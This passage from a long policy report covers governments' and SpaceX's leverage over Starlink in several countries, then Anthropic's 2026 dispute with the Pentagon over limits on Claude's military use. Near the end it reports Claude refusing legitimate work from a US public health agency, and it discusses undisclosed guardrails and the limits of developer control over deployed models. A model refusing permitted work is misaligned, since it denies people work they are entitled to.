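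Himes went furthest, by threatening SpaceX's income. He told Musk that, until he had satisfactory answers, he would find it difficult to keep supporting money for the satellites that SpaceX builds for the government. He gave a similar warning to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in a classified message that CNN obtained in part. Himes is due to chair the committee from January, when he will have more options than writing letters. Mollman describes one, known as ring-fencing, in which the annual intelligence bill withholds money from a project until the recipient meets set conditions.

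Congress had imposed no such restriction when Himes made the threat, and he may not find the votes. The restriction would cut funding for one set of satellites to penalize SpaceX for what happened on another. The armed forces need the satellites and rockets that the money pays for, so a cut large enough to worry SpaceX could also hurt the Pentagon.

### What the contract left open

A congressional aide told the Associated Press that Starshield was created partly because of worries in Congress about Musk's control of Starlink. As the customer, the government was supposed to make the decisions. In practice, SpaceX can still restrict the service because it runs the network, and under the contract the Pentagon can presumably also ask for restrictions.

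SpaceX and the government could therefore each blame the other with little risk. Musk cited the government's authority over Starshield, while the government blamed a malfunction or no one. Musk could hardly have said that the decision belonged to the president if SpaceX had been the only party involved, for instance as a donor of terminals in 2022. Rubio would have found it harder to say that the slowdown just happened if the government had run the satellites itself.

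Shared control can protect a user if both parties must agree before either restricts the service, but nothing in the public accounts suggests that Starshield worked that way. Either party could apparently slow the service, and neither had to warn Ukraine, give a reason or say who ordered it. Himes may be right that the contract gave SpaceX no authority to act alone, but that restriction was of limited use to Ukraine if it couldn't find out whether SpaceX had complied.

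Ukraine gets its Starshield access through the US government, which is the customer. It would therefore be up to the US government to pursue a breach of the contract, and it may have ordered the slowdown itself. The arrangement expires in 2027 and Ukraine wants to begin talks on extending it, according to h.ua's *Зеленський повідомив про нові системні обмеження швидкості Starshield в Україні* (2026). To extend it, Ukraine will have to negotiate with the government it suspects of using the service against it.

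## Starlink in trade talks and diplomacy

Ukraine has had to deal with Washington, SpaceX and Elon Musk at once, often without knowing which of them was behind a decision. Other governments had the same problem in 2025. Trump returned to office that January and gave Musk a White House post, where he directed cuts to federal agencies while still running SpaceX. American diplomats promoted Starlink abroad, and American negotiators reportedly used it to threaten Ukraine. Musk also dealt with foreign governments himself, quarrelling in public with Poland's foreign minister and reportedly talking in private with Vladimir Putin.

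### Licences and tariffs

Starlink needs a licence in each country where it sells its service, and some regulators had kept it waiting for years. On 7 May 2025 the Washington Post reported on internal State Department messages about these delays. According to *US is pushing Starlink on nations facing tariffs* (Kilander, 2025), the messages showed embassies pressing governments to remove obstacles for American satellite companies, often naming Starlink. In one cable, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told staff that "U.S. government advocacy is essential" to preserve a "first-mover" advantage. Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat on the House oversight committee, quoted the cable in a letter released by House Oversight Democrats (2025).

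Lesotho, a small country in southern Africa, is the clearest case. In April 2025 Trump announced a 50% tariff on its goods. Two weeks later its communications regulator met Starlink's representatives, and the company received a ten-year licence. A State Department memo said Lesotho was negotiating a trade deal and "hopes that licensing Starlink demonstrates goodwill". The investigative newsroom ProPublica found that the American embassy had spent weeks helping Starlink get the licence. A large multinational complained that Lesotho had exempted Starlink from rules its competitors had to follow.

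India also sped up its approvals but attached its own conditions. A person briefed by Indian leaders told the Post that Starlink would probably not be an explicit part of the trade talks, but that India saw approval as "an important lubricant". In Bangladesh, American diplomats had lobbied for Starlink since the Biden years and helped arrange a conversation between Musk and the country's leader, but approval came only after Trump took office. In Rest of World's *When Musk joined Trump, countries rolled out the red carpet for Starlink*, the head of the country's internet providers' association said he had never seen a provider get permission so quickly. Islam's *How Starlink became the world's internet alternative* counts at least 13 countries where Starlink was activated or approved while Musk served in the government.

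The documents show diplomats asking for licences, and governments that faced tariffs deciding it would be wise to grant them. Cyprus Mail's *Starlink approvals pushed under Trump tariff pressure* (2025) notes that they don't show the administration demanding favours for Starlink in exchange for lower tariffs. When the Post published its story, Washington had struck no trade deals since announcing the tariffs, so nobody yet knew whether granting the licences had worked. Some of the 13 approvals would surely have come anyway, since Starlink had been applying for years and many people in these countries wanted it.

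### Pressure on Gambia

The United States pressed Gambia, a West African country of 2.7 million people, to license Starlink, according to a ProPublica investigation based on State Department records and dozens of interviews, most of them anonymous. In early February 2025 the American ambassador, Sharon Cromer, visited the communications minister, Lamin Jabbi, who had been slow to approve the licence. According to two people in the room and notes taken at the time, she listed the ways the United States supported Gambia and mentioned that some were under review, including a $25 million electricity project. Jabbi's deputy, Hassan Jallow, understood this as a veiled threat to cut the money.

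On 19 March Jabbi and Jallow met Starlink's representatives in Washington. Jallow recalled one of them saying, "We want our license now." The meeting ended without agreement, and Starlink told the two men it was cancelling their State Department appointment because it was no longer needed. The same day, Cromer wrote to Gambia's president, asking him to "facilitate the necessary approvals". Officials in Washington raised the matter again with Gambia's attorney general in late April. Jabbi had still not given way when ProPublica published its account in May.

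ProPublica obtained a copy of the letter. Whether Cromer was threatening aid is a matter of interpretation, because she may only have been describing a review of the whole aid budget that was under way. She did not respond to ProPublica's questions. But an ambassador who brings up endangered aid at a meeting about a company's licence can expect the minister to connect the two. Starlink's power to cancel a foreign minister's appointment with the State Department is harder to explain as ordinary diplomacy.

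### What is ordinary about this, and what isn't

Governments have long promoted their national companies. The Biden administration urged embassies to support Starlink and other satellite services, and Cromer began helping Starlink during that time. Gambia's regulator wanted an $85,000 licence fee, which Starlink thought too high, and she reported to Washington that local officials had "pressured" the regulator to drop it. Evan Swarztrauber of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told the Post that few people would object to such advocacy if someone other than Musk ran SpaceX. He argued that countries that turn down American satellites will end up with Chinese ones.

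Former ambassadors told ProPublica that they too had sought deals for American companies, but had done so by describing the benefits of American investment and had avoided any hint of punishment. Musk's position made matters worse, because he had spent at least $288 million on the 2024 election and was helping to decide which aid programmes and embassies survived. The White House said he had nothing to do with deals involving Starlink. Connolly asked the State Department's inspector general to investigate, citing a rule that bars officials from using their position to endorse a product. The legal case is weaker than his letter suggests, because the rule makes an exception for officials with legal authority to promote American business, which the letter left out.

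These objections would apply to any product the diplomats promoted. Starlink carries a further risk because SpaceX can withdraw it after a country's citizens have come to need it, whereas a country that buys tractors to please Washington keeps them if relations later sour. Gambian opponents worried that Starlink would drive out local providers and then raise its prices, leaving the government with little leverage. Telecoms supply at least a fifth of Gambia's tax revenue. Industry analysts told ProPublica that Musk's refusal to provide service in part of Ukraine had made people warier of relying on him.

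The political theorist Alina Utrata argues in *Starlink, the Cloud, and Corporate Dependency* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the US government benefits when American companies own infrastructure on which other states depend. She compares Starlink with the oil companies and telegraph consortiums of the British Empire, though a government could at least physically take over a telegraph station. The State Department seems to accept part of the argument, since it recommends Starlink over "compromised Chinese competitors". That recommendation makes sense only if it matters which government a network operator answers to, and other countries can raise the same concern about an American operator.

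No published cable suggests that officials wanted licences so they could later threaten anyone with a cutoff. Such a threat would also have had little force in most of these countries. Lesotho had barely begun to use Starlink and had far more to fear from a 50% tariff than from losing the service. A cutoff would have been a more serious threat to Ukraine, whose army had relied on Starlink for three years.

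### The minerals negotiations

In February 2025 the United States was pressing Ukraine for access to its critical minerals as repayment for wartime aid. After Zelenskyy turned down a first proposal from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, American negotiators raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink, according to three sources in Shalal and Roulette's Reuters report, *US could cut Ukraine's access to Starlink internet services over minerals*. The subject came up again when Keith Kellogg, Trump's envoy for Ukraine, met Zelenskyy in Kyiv. One source briefed on the talks said the Americans told Ukraine it faced an imminent shutoff if it did not reach a deal.

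Musk replied on X, "This is false," and "Reuters is lying," according to Data Center Dynamics' *Elon Musk denies reports that US threatened to shut off Starlink access*. Kyiv Independent's *Musk denies US threat to cut Starlink over Ukraine minerals deal* reports that he offered no evidence. His denial is some evidence of what SpaceX intended, but weaker evidence of what Kellogg or others said, since nobody has placed him in those meetings. The White House did not immediately respond to Reuters, and Rubio later said that no one had made any such threat. Three people agree that the negotiators raised the subject, but the only source for the ultimatum heard about it second-hand.

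Later accounts differ from Reuters on who made the threat. Reuters attributed it to American negotiators, whereas an essay in *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to Musk. If Reuters is right, a government threatened to use a private company's network against an ally, even though it didn't pay for most of the service. Poland's digital minister pointed out that Poland was paying for Ukraine's Starlink under a commercial agreement, according to UNN's *Musk calls Reuters' information about US threats to cut off Starlink*. The negotiators would presumably have needed SpaceX's cooperation or a legal order to carry out the threat. Musk was working in the White House, so the Ukrainians had little reason to doubt that SpaceX would cooperate.

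Ukraine agreed to terms on minerals soon afterwards, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Ukraine agrees to terms of critical minerals deal with US, sources say*. It is impossible to say how far Starlink contributed, because Ukraine also needed American weapons and wanted security guarantees. Ukraine also looked for another supplier. Eutelsat, the French owner of OneWeb, discussed replacing Starlink with the European Union and said it could match Starlink's coverage and response speed in Europe. But it had only 600 low-orbit satellites against Starlink's 7,000, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Telecoms company Eutelsat in talks with EU to provide satellite internet* (2025). By August, six months after the US government reportedly made the threat, Ukraine had asked to buy more Starlink service through that government, which would increase its dependence on it. The State Department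 approved a possible sale worth $150 million, according to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency's *Ukraine* (2025).

### Musk's quarrel with Poland

On 9 March 2025 Musk himself wrote on X that Ukraine's troops depended on Starlink and that the "entire front line would collapse if I turned it off". Radosław Sikorski, Poland's foreign minister, replied that Poland was paying about $50 million a year for the service and would look for other suppliers if SpaceX proved unreliable. BBC's *Musk and Rubio spar with Polish minister over Starlink in Ukraine* reports that Rubio then accused Sikorski of making things up and told him to say thank you. Musk called Sikorski a "small man" who paid "a tiny fraction of the cost", and added that "there is no substitute for Starlink".

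Poland was in fact funding about half of Ukraine's 42,000 terminals, according to Kyiv Independent's *Rubio, Musk clash with Polish FM over Starlink in Ukraine*. Sikorski had threatened to take Poland's business elsewhere, and Musk's last remark explains why the threat was weak. Paying for half the terminals would normally give a customer some influence over the supplier, but only if the customer could switch to another. Poland kept paying, and some of the opposition blamed Sikorski for the quarrel. A former deputy foreign minister suggested that his posts might lead Washington to withdraw its troops from Poland.

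Musk made no explicit threat in his original post, and he followed it with his promise never to turn off the terminals or use Starlink as a "bargaining chip", according to Notes from Poland's *Rubio and Musk criticise Polish foreign minister in dispute over Ukraine Starlinks* (2025). The promise had no legal force and did not mention slowing the service down. If Musk did order the speed cap of October 2026 out of anger at Ukraine's refinery attacks, he kept the terminals on as promised but broke his promise not to use Starlink as a bargaining chip.

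Investors had begun backing a European alternative before the quarrel. Eutelsat's shares rose by as much as 650% in the preceding week, Notes from Poland reported, and the European Union was already planning its own network. The Benton Institute's *Starlink's rapid global rollout complicated by Elon Musk's ties* describes Musk's closeness to Trump as turning from an asset into a hindrance abroad. Customers can punish a supplier for this kind of behaviour, but building or buying a replacement takes years.

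### Taiwan

Taiwan has an obvious use for satellite internet because it depends on undersea cables that China could cut in a war. Talks with SpaceX reportedly broke down in 2022. Taiwanese law required a local chairperson and capped foreign ownership at 49%, but SpaceX insisted on full control, according to Domino Theory's *Not so fast on Starlink for Taiwan*. By the end of 2023, Musk had also proposed making Taiwan a special administrative region of China, like Hong Kong, and had described the island as an integral part of China. Because of these public statements, Taiwan looked for other partners, including OneWeb and Amazon.

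The reported Russian request is much less certain. *Elon Musk's Secret Conversations With Vladimir Putin* (Grove, Strobel and colleagues, 2024), published in The Wall Street Journal in October 2024, reported that Musk had been in regular contact with Putin since late 2022, and that Putin once asked him not to activate Starlink over Taiwan as a favour to China's leader, Xi Jinping. The account of this request came from two unnamed sources, according to *Elon Musk reportedly in contact with Vladimir Putin* (The Express Tribune, 2024). The Associated Press's own source confirmed that the two men had spoken by phone, but not how often, when or about what (Klepper and Mascaro, 2024, *Here's a look at Musk's contact with Putin and why it matters*). The Kremlin called the story false and acknowledged only one conversation, before 2022. Musk had said much the same in 2022.

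None of these accounts says that Musk agreed. Starlink was not serving Taiwan when the story appeared, but the ownership law already explained that. If the request was real, Putin treated Taiwan's wartime communications as a matter to settle with a businessman rather than with the American government. China also had a way to influence Musk, because his car company, Tesla, has a large factory in Shanghai.

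On 21 July 2026 Taiwan's parliament, usually deeply divided, removed the legal obstacle to Starlink. It voted across party lines to let officials exempt companies from the ownership rules case by case, after weighing national security among other factors, according to AFP's *Taiwan lawmakers remove legal hurdles for Starlink to operate* (2026). SpaceX has said that Taiwan is not a high priority, according to Chung's *Taiwan opens door to Starlink* (2026). The reason may be commercial, since Taiwan is a small market with good broadband, but the change in the law makes the company's absence look more like a choice. The day after the vote, Wu Cheng-wen, the science and technology minister, said that foreign operators were welcome if they would help protect Taiwan's sovereignty, and complained that SpaceX talked only about business.

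In September Taiwan chose Amazon's satellite service, Amazon Leo, for its government network (Chuang, 2026, *Taiwan taps Amazon Leo for next-generation government satellite network*). The service had not yet reached full service that summer. Choosing Amazon avoids reliance on Musk, but Amazon is also an American company, so Washington could still pressure it. That risk may be reasonable for a country that already counts on American help against an invasion, but Ukraine's experience that autumn made it look larger. In November Taiwan's space agency cited the Starlink disruptions as it promoted a constellation of more than 300 satellites shared with other countries (Aviation Week, *Citing Starlink Problems, Taiwan Pushes 300-Sat Multinational Network*). Taiwan's own programme so far consists of six satellites, which will arrive too late for the government's 2027 target.

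## Brazil, Iran and India: three attempts to bind Starlink by law

Taiwan dealt with its doubts about SpaceX by turning to other suppliers, while Brazil, Iran and India tried to control Starlink by law. Starlink complied with Brazil's Supreme Court within days. India has made the company accept strict conditions before it can sell any subscriptions. Iran has won repeated rulings since 2023, but the terminals on its territory still work.

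### Brazil freezes the accounts

The Brazilian case began with X, Musk's social network. Alexandre de Moraes, a Supreme Court justice, had fined X for ignoring orders to remove certain users. X closed its Brazilian office on 17 August 2024, after Musk said the court was trying to hold X's local representative personally responsible, according to Silicon UK's *Brazil Unfreezes Starlink, X Bank Accounts After Funds Transfer*. The court then had little of X to act against, but Starlink still had a Brazilian subsidiary, paying customers and money in Brazilian banks. The court froze Starlink's accounts on 29 August, according to Reuters' *Brazil judge blocks accounts of Musk's Starlink on platform X's case* (2024).

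Moraes then ordered internet providers to block X, which had 20 million users in Brazil. The block would last until X removed profiles with anti-democratic or criminal content, paid its fines and named a legal representative. Anyone who reached X through a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location, faced a fine of 50,000 reais ($8,900) a day.

Starlink appealed against the freeze, arguing that it had no part in the X case, but another justice, Cristiano Zanin, rejected the appeal (Fortune, 2024). As an internet provider, Starlink also had to block X. It informally told Anatel, the telecoms regulator, that it would not do so until Moraes released its money. Within days it agreed to block X, while still calling the freeze illegal, according to ABC News' *Musk's Starlink backtracks and will comply with judge's order to block X*.

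On 11 September Moraes ordered the banks to transfer 18.35 million reais to the treasury and then unblocked the accounts, according to JURIST's *Brazil justice unblocks X and Starlink bank accounts* (2024). Saudi Gazette reported that nearly 11 million reais ($2 million) came from Starlink and the rest from X, so Starlink paid about three-fifths of X's fines.

Two million dollars is trivial for SpaceX, so the fines alone can't explain why it backed down. The freeze put more money at risk, since Starlink had warned its Brazilian customers that it might have trouble receiving their payments. Refusing to block X was also a separate offence from anything X had done, and a provider that openly defies the Supreme Court puts its operating licence at risk. Starlink's statement gave no reason for the reversal, so it is hard to tell which of these mattered most.

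The obvious objection to the freeze is that it made one company pay for another's debts, which courts normally don't allow. Musk controlled both, but in 2024 they had different shareholders, and SpaceX's investors had no say in how X treated Brazilian judges. In Moraes's favour, X had put itself out of reach by closing its office, and if that had worked, any foreign platform could have escaped a fine the same way. But when a panel of justices upheld the ban on X, it did not discuss the freeze, which was the more doubtful of the two measures. SpaceX has since absorbed X, so the objection would carry less weight today. Starlink's customers might see the merger as a further risk, since a dispute over a social network could again disrupt their internet service.

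### Iran wins its case and nothing happens

A Starlink terminal transmits as well as receives, so international law treats it as a radio station. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, administers the treaty rules on radio frequencies. Under Article 18 of those rules, nobody may operate a transmitting station without a licence from the government responsible for it, which for a satellite terminal is the government of the country where the terminal is.

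Resolution 22 also requires the country that registered the satellite network's frequencies with the ITU to limit terminals abroad, "to the extent practicable", to those the local government has authorised. If unauthorised terminals appear, the local government must do what it can to stop them, and the registering country must cooperate as fully as possible. These duties fall on governments because the ITU is a treaty organisation with no direct authority over SpaceX.

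Norway is the registering country for the Starlink satellites in dispute, and acted for itself and the United States. Tech Policy Press reports that Iran detected smuggled terminals in September 2022 and complained without success to the American telecoms regulator and the UN Security Council. In 2023 Iran went to the ITU's Radio Regulations Board, a twelve-member panel that interprets the rules.

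ITU's web page *Provision of Starlink satellite services* lists the Board's decisions. By late 2023 the Board had found that service from Iranian territory directly contravened the rules. SpaceX's terms of service forbade such use, but the Board held that this was not enough and that the operator had to disable the terminals.

The argument then turned to whether SpaceX could find the terminals in Iran. The United States said it was not practicable to check the location of every terminal. The Board replied that terminals in Iran displayed a warning in English and Persian, so the network evidently did check. SpaceX had disabled the terminals that Iran individually identified, but there was no evidence that it had looked for others. In late 2025 the Board also cited a recent mass disconnection in another area. Judging by the number of terminals, this was the one in Myanmar.

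Norway also argued that the rules did not explicitly require it to make SpaceX act. This defence had some merit, because the Board itself had described the duty to locate and disable terminals as implied. In March 2026 the Board nevertheless found Norway in breach, but it concluded that it had no authority to suspend the frequency rights of a satellite network whose registering government disobeyed Resolution 22. The United States said the Board was exceeding its mandate even by finding a breach.

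Iran asked for a suspension again that summer and received the same answer, according to the ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026). Neither Norway nor the United States had replied to Iran's complaint. The Board will report the problem to a conference in 2027, where governments can rewrite the rules. The trade journalist de Selding presents both the dispute and Russia's jamming as signs of how little the ITU can enforce (*On Starlink in Iran & Russia jamming of European satellites*).

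Starlink terminals in Iran kept working because no one with power over SpaceX would make it switch them off. Many of the subscriptions were tied to addresses outside Iran, and laser links between satellites can carry the traffic to ground stations abroad. SpaceX therefore had no licence, bank account or building in Iran that the government could take away.

### The case for breaking the rule

Iran can still punish users. Having or using a terminal carries six months to two years in prison, and importing one carries up to five years, as Karymova (2026) reported for the Russian state broadcaster's site Vesti, citing Al Jazeera. Iranian authorities promised a continued crackdown on Starlink and further internet restrictions in October 2026, according to Dominican Republic Post's *Iran targets Starlink as ‘tool of war’* (2026). A rule that requires the local government's consent lets that government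 close the one route it doesn't control. Iran has also ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects the freedom to seek and share information across borders. The exiled opposition sees it this way, and Hakamian (2026), in *Iran’s War on Starlink Has Entered a New Phase*, treats the complaint to Norway as part of a campaign by the regime.

Iran's government says its enemies use Starlink. On 4 October it summoned Norway's ambassador and demanded "effective and immediate" action, according to Xinhua's *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over Oslo's inaction on Starlink's "unauthorized" operations* (2026). *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over US weaponization of Starlink for subversion* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet PressTV, alleges that American and Israeli intelligence agencies use Starlink to contact agents inside the country. PressTV is not a reliable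 source, but the claim is not absurd in wartime. Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, who heads the staff of Iran's cyberspace council, said Iran had disrupted Starlink during the unrest of January 2026, according to APA's *Iran says Starlink would be a legitimate target* (2026). By 1 December SpaceX was denying that Iran itself used the network, according to SatNews' *SpaceX Denies Starlink Use by Iran as Dispute Escalates Over Terminals* (2026).

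The argument for the users is good, but it lets SpaceX choose which countries' licensing laws to respect. The company disconnected illegal terminals in Myanmar but leaves similar ones running in Iran. Many people would approve of both decisions. But the next government that SpaceX ignores may have a better record than Iran's, and it would have no more power to object.

### India sets its terms first

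India negotiated before Starlink had any customers there. A minister told the Parliament of India that the Department of Telecommunications granted Starlink a licence on 6 June 2025, after the company agreed to the security conditions. Each satellite system must have its own ground station, or gateway, in India and route Indian traffic through it, according to the department. The licence also bars Starlink from copying or decrypting Indian data abroad, the Deccan Herald reported.

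India requires satellite operators to keep functions such as lawful interception and terminal monitoring in the country, according to the law firm AZB & Partners (2025). TelecomTalk reports that the interception equipment must connect to the government's central monitoring system and that moving terminals must report their position every minute or every 2.6 km. Before Starlink received even preliminary approval, it had to agree to block websites and collect metadata (records of who communicated with whom and when), according to another TelecomTalk report.

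Some conditions depend on location. The government can designate monitoring zones within 50 km of a land border and up to 200 nautical miles out to sea, and operators must not provide service in a buffer strip along the international border. The government, rather than SpaceX, would draw these geofences.

India's Telecommunications Act of 2023 also allows the government to suspend any telecoms service in a public emergency or for public safety, and Indian authorities have often cut mobile internet during unrest. A licensed satellite operator would have to obey such an order, as phone companies do. Without this requirement, a smuggled or legal Starlink terminal could keep a district online after every local network had been shut down.

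India has particular reason to worry about satellite links because gunmen who attacked Mumbai in November 2008 carried a satellite phone. Hindustan Times' *26/11 attack and strict satellite rules* (2026) connects those attacks with India's slow clearance of Starlink. It adds that India has authorised only Starlink's first-generation network of 4,408 satellites, less than half of the fleet.

Eighteen months after the licence, Starlink still can't sell its service. On 8 October 2026 the communications ministry said that the company must pass security reviews before it can apply for radio spectrum, and gave no timetable (EconoTimes, *Starlink's India Rollout Awaits Security Reviews Before Spectrum Requests*, 2026). Musk accused "oligarchs" of blocking him. The communications minister answered that three operators held licences, that security clearances were still pending and that the home ministry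 would decide (Kumar, *Starlink row*, 2026). If Starlink's competitors are waiting too, favouritism looks less likely, but it can't be ruled out, because a delay does less harm to an Indian company that already sells ground-based broadband.

On 4 December SpaceX said it had accepted every security requirement and was waiting for final approvals and spectrum, according to IANS's *Starlink says it has met security conditions, awaits final India approval* (2026). The Hitavada's *Met security conditions, awaiting final India approval, says Starlink* (2026) says the statement was a response to reports that the company had resisted the conditions. American tariff pressure may have hastened the licence in 2025, but Starlink still lacks permission to operate.

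### What each state could take away

| State | What SpaceX stood to lose there | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Money in local banks, an operating licence, paying customers | Blocked X within days and paid part of its fines |
| India | A licence, and entry to a market of 1.4 billion people | Accepted all security conditions before launch |
| Iran | Nothing of its own | Disabled the terminals Iran identified and left others running |

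The pattern is clear, but three cases can't prove that local assets caused it. Iran is also an enemy of the United States, and SpaceX might have ignored its licensing law even with an office in Tehran. A company can also choose to respect a law that nobody can enforce, and SpaceX acted against illegal terminals in Myanmar although it had no licence there to protect. Brazil provides better evidence of compulsion, because SpaceX carried out an order while protesting at how the court had treated it.

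Timing also matters, because a government can refuse a service more easily before people rely on it. India can withhold permission without disrupting any village or hospital, since none yet depends on Starlink. Brazil had less freedom because revoking Starlink's licence would have cut off Brazilian customers. The company wanted to keep the revenue from those customers, which gave the government leverage, but their reliance on the service also gave the government a reason not to revoke the licence.

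Governments can use all these powers to censor. Moraes used his to keep 20 million people off X, in a dispute that began with orders to silence particular users. India's conditions would let the government read messages, block websites and locate terminals, and Iran's leaders would surely like the same powers. Whether such controls protect the public depends on who can challenge their use. In Brazil, X's supporters could argue before judges, and Starlink could appeal, though it lost. An Iranian with a smuggled dish has some protection only because the Iranian state cannot give SpaceX orders.

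### Ordering a shutdown and ordering supply

Brazil, Iran and India all wanted to limit what Starlink did, whereas Ukraine needed it to keep serving around Kherson in 2022 and again in the autumn of 2026. The tools that worked in Brazil and India are much weaker for forcing a company to keep providing service.

A government that wants a service switched off can partly block it by seizing dishes, jamming signals or prosecuting users. It can also threaten to revoke the licence. If the company already wants to leave, revoking the licence only completes its departure, and freezing its accounts makes it harder to bill customers and pay for local operations. Fines might still work on a company with enough at stake in the country, though X had shown how quickly a company can close an office.

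Keeping a region connected also requires SpaceX to keep running and renewing the whole network, while turning it off only requires changing a setting. Indian police could seize the antennas at a gateway, but that would not give India control of the satellites. None of the security conditions described above obliges Starlink to keep serving India or to give warning before it withdraws.

Breaches of a duty to supply are also harder to prove. Iran showed that Starlink was available by connecting a terminal inside the country, but Ukraine had no similar way to test whether a slowdown was deliberate. A useful duty would therefore have to specify where the service must work and at what speed, and give someone outside the company access to its logs. Otherwise the supplier could weaken the service and call it a malfunction. A customer with a contract might sue, but damages would come too late to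 help a military unit that had lost contact in battle.

Governments compel supply in other industries. Many restrict when an electricity or water company may disconnect a household, and some can appoint an administrator to run a failed utility. These powers work because the pipes, cables and control rooms are inside the country. SpaceX's headquarters and engineers are in the United States, so an administrator in Kyiv or Brasília could not take over its operations. The US government has legal powers to order supply, but Ukraine could not invoke them itself.

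## Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026: a developer's limits on military use

In February 2026 the US government threatened to order Anthropic, the frontier AI developer that makes the Claude models, to supply them. Anthropic let the American military use Claude, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop both limits, and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then declared the company a security risk and began removing Claude from military systems, instead of compelling Anthropic to supply it. By late September two federal courts had ruled on the dispute, with opposite results.

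### Claude on classified networks

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms. After 18 months of vetting, Anthropic received a Top Secret clearance, which allows it to support classified projects. In July 2025 it won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million.

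Anthropic gave the Pentagon more freedom than it gave ordinary customers. For example, the military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and to mount cyberattacks. But the usage policy had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon granted the clearance and signed the agreement while both limits were in force.

### "All lawful purposes"

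In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses" (also worded as "any lawful use" and "all lawful purposes"). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, ordered his department to put the term into every contract for AI services.

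Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the limits in a long email exchange. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where mistakes could be grave. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address, so promising to obey the law would not be enough. He also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

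Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's limits on these uses would have barely restricted the military at the time, and the dispute was mostly about who had the right to set them.

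One of two incidents that made the Pentagon more suspicious of Anthropic was a meeting in December 2025. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders told officials there that they would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either limit. He described this as Anthropic claiming an "approval role" in military operations. Anthropic was offering to relax its limits in an emergency, but the offer does resemble requiring a phone call to a chief executive. As Sharon Weinberger pointed out, nobody has to make such a call before flying a Lockheed Martin jet.

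The other incident concerned the 3 January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the press reported that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software contractor, about Claude's role in the operation. Michael wrote that this made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software working. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei told the Pentagon that he did not object to Claude's use in the operation, and Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it.

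Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, to force Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

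Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide what it asked for. Just over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

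A supply-chain risk designation is a government finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems, and it excludes the supplier from defence work. Hegseth made Anthropic's designation formal on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo in which Michael described the company as hostile. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

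### What Anthropic can change after delivery

An AI model is essentially a large file of numbers, called parameters, that are set during training and determine how the model responds. Most customers use Claude over the internet, so Anthropic can refuse them service at any time. But Anthropic gives the Pentagon a copy of the model, which runs on systems the company cannot access. The California court described what Anthropic could still control, and the government did not contest that description.

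| Means of control | What Anthropic can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teach a model to refuse certain requests before delivery | Retrain a copy it has already delivered |
| New versions | Offer a replacement that behaves differently | Install it without the Pentagon's testing and approval |
| Monitoring | Include a safeguard that scores requests for risk | Read the requests or scores, or interrupt the model |
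| Contract | Forbid a use, and complain or sue if it learns of a breach | Detect or block the forbidden use |
| Remote access | Nothing | Alter the model or shut it down |

Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported in April that the company had also told the appeals court it had no "kill switch" for a deployed model. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". In California the government offered no evidence that this was possible, and the judge treated the point as conceded.

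The two limits that caused the dispute were therefore purely contractual. If the Pentagon had used Claude Gov for mass surveillance, Anthropic could not have seen or stopped it. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, but any veto it had was weak, because it would have had to find out about a breach and then go to court.

The government's argument about future models was stronger. It worried that Anthropic might build undisclosed guardrails into its products, according to Lawfare, a legal affairs site. In July government lawyers argued that AI models are hard for the Pentagon to evaluate because they are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Fortune (2026). The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version on realistic tasks before approving it. But testers can check only the situations they think of, so a model might still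 refuse an untested request in battle.

A model can refuse legitimate work even if its maker has no bad intent. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, because the agency was using the commercial version. Anthropic helped fix the problem. The Pentagon's models are meant to avoid such refusals, but they probably don't avoid all of them.

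This is a good reason to test models thoroughly and keep a backup. It is a weaker reason to exclude Anthropic, because the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model. If the Pentagon buys from a rival, it will have a supplier it trusts more but the same technical problem.

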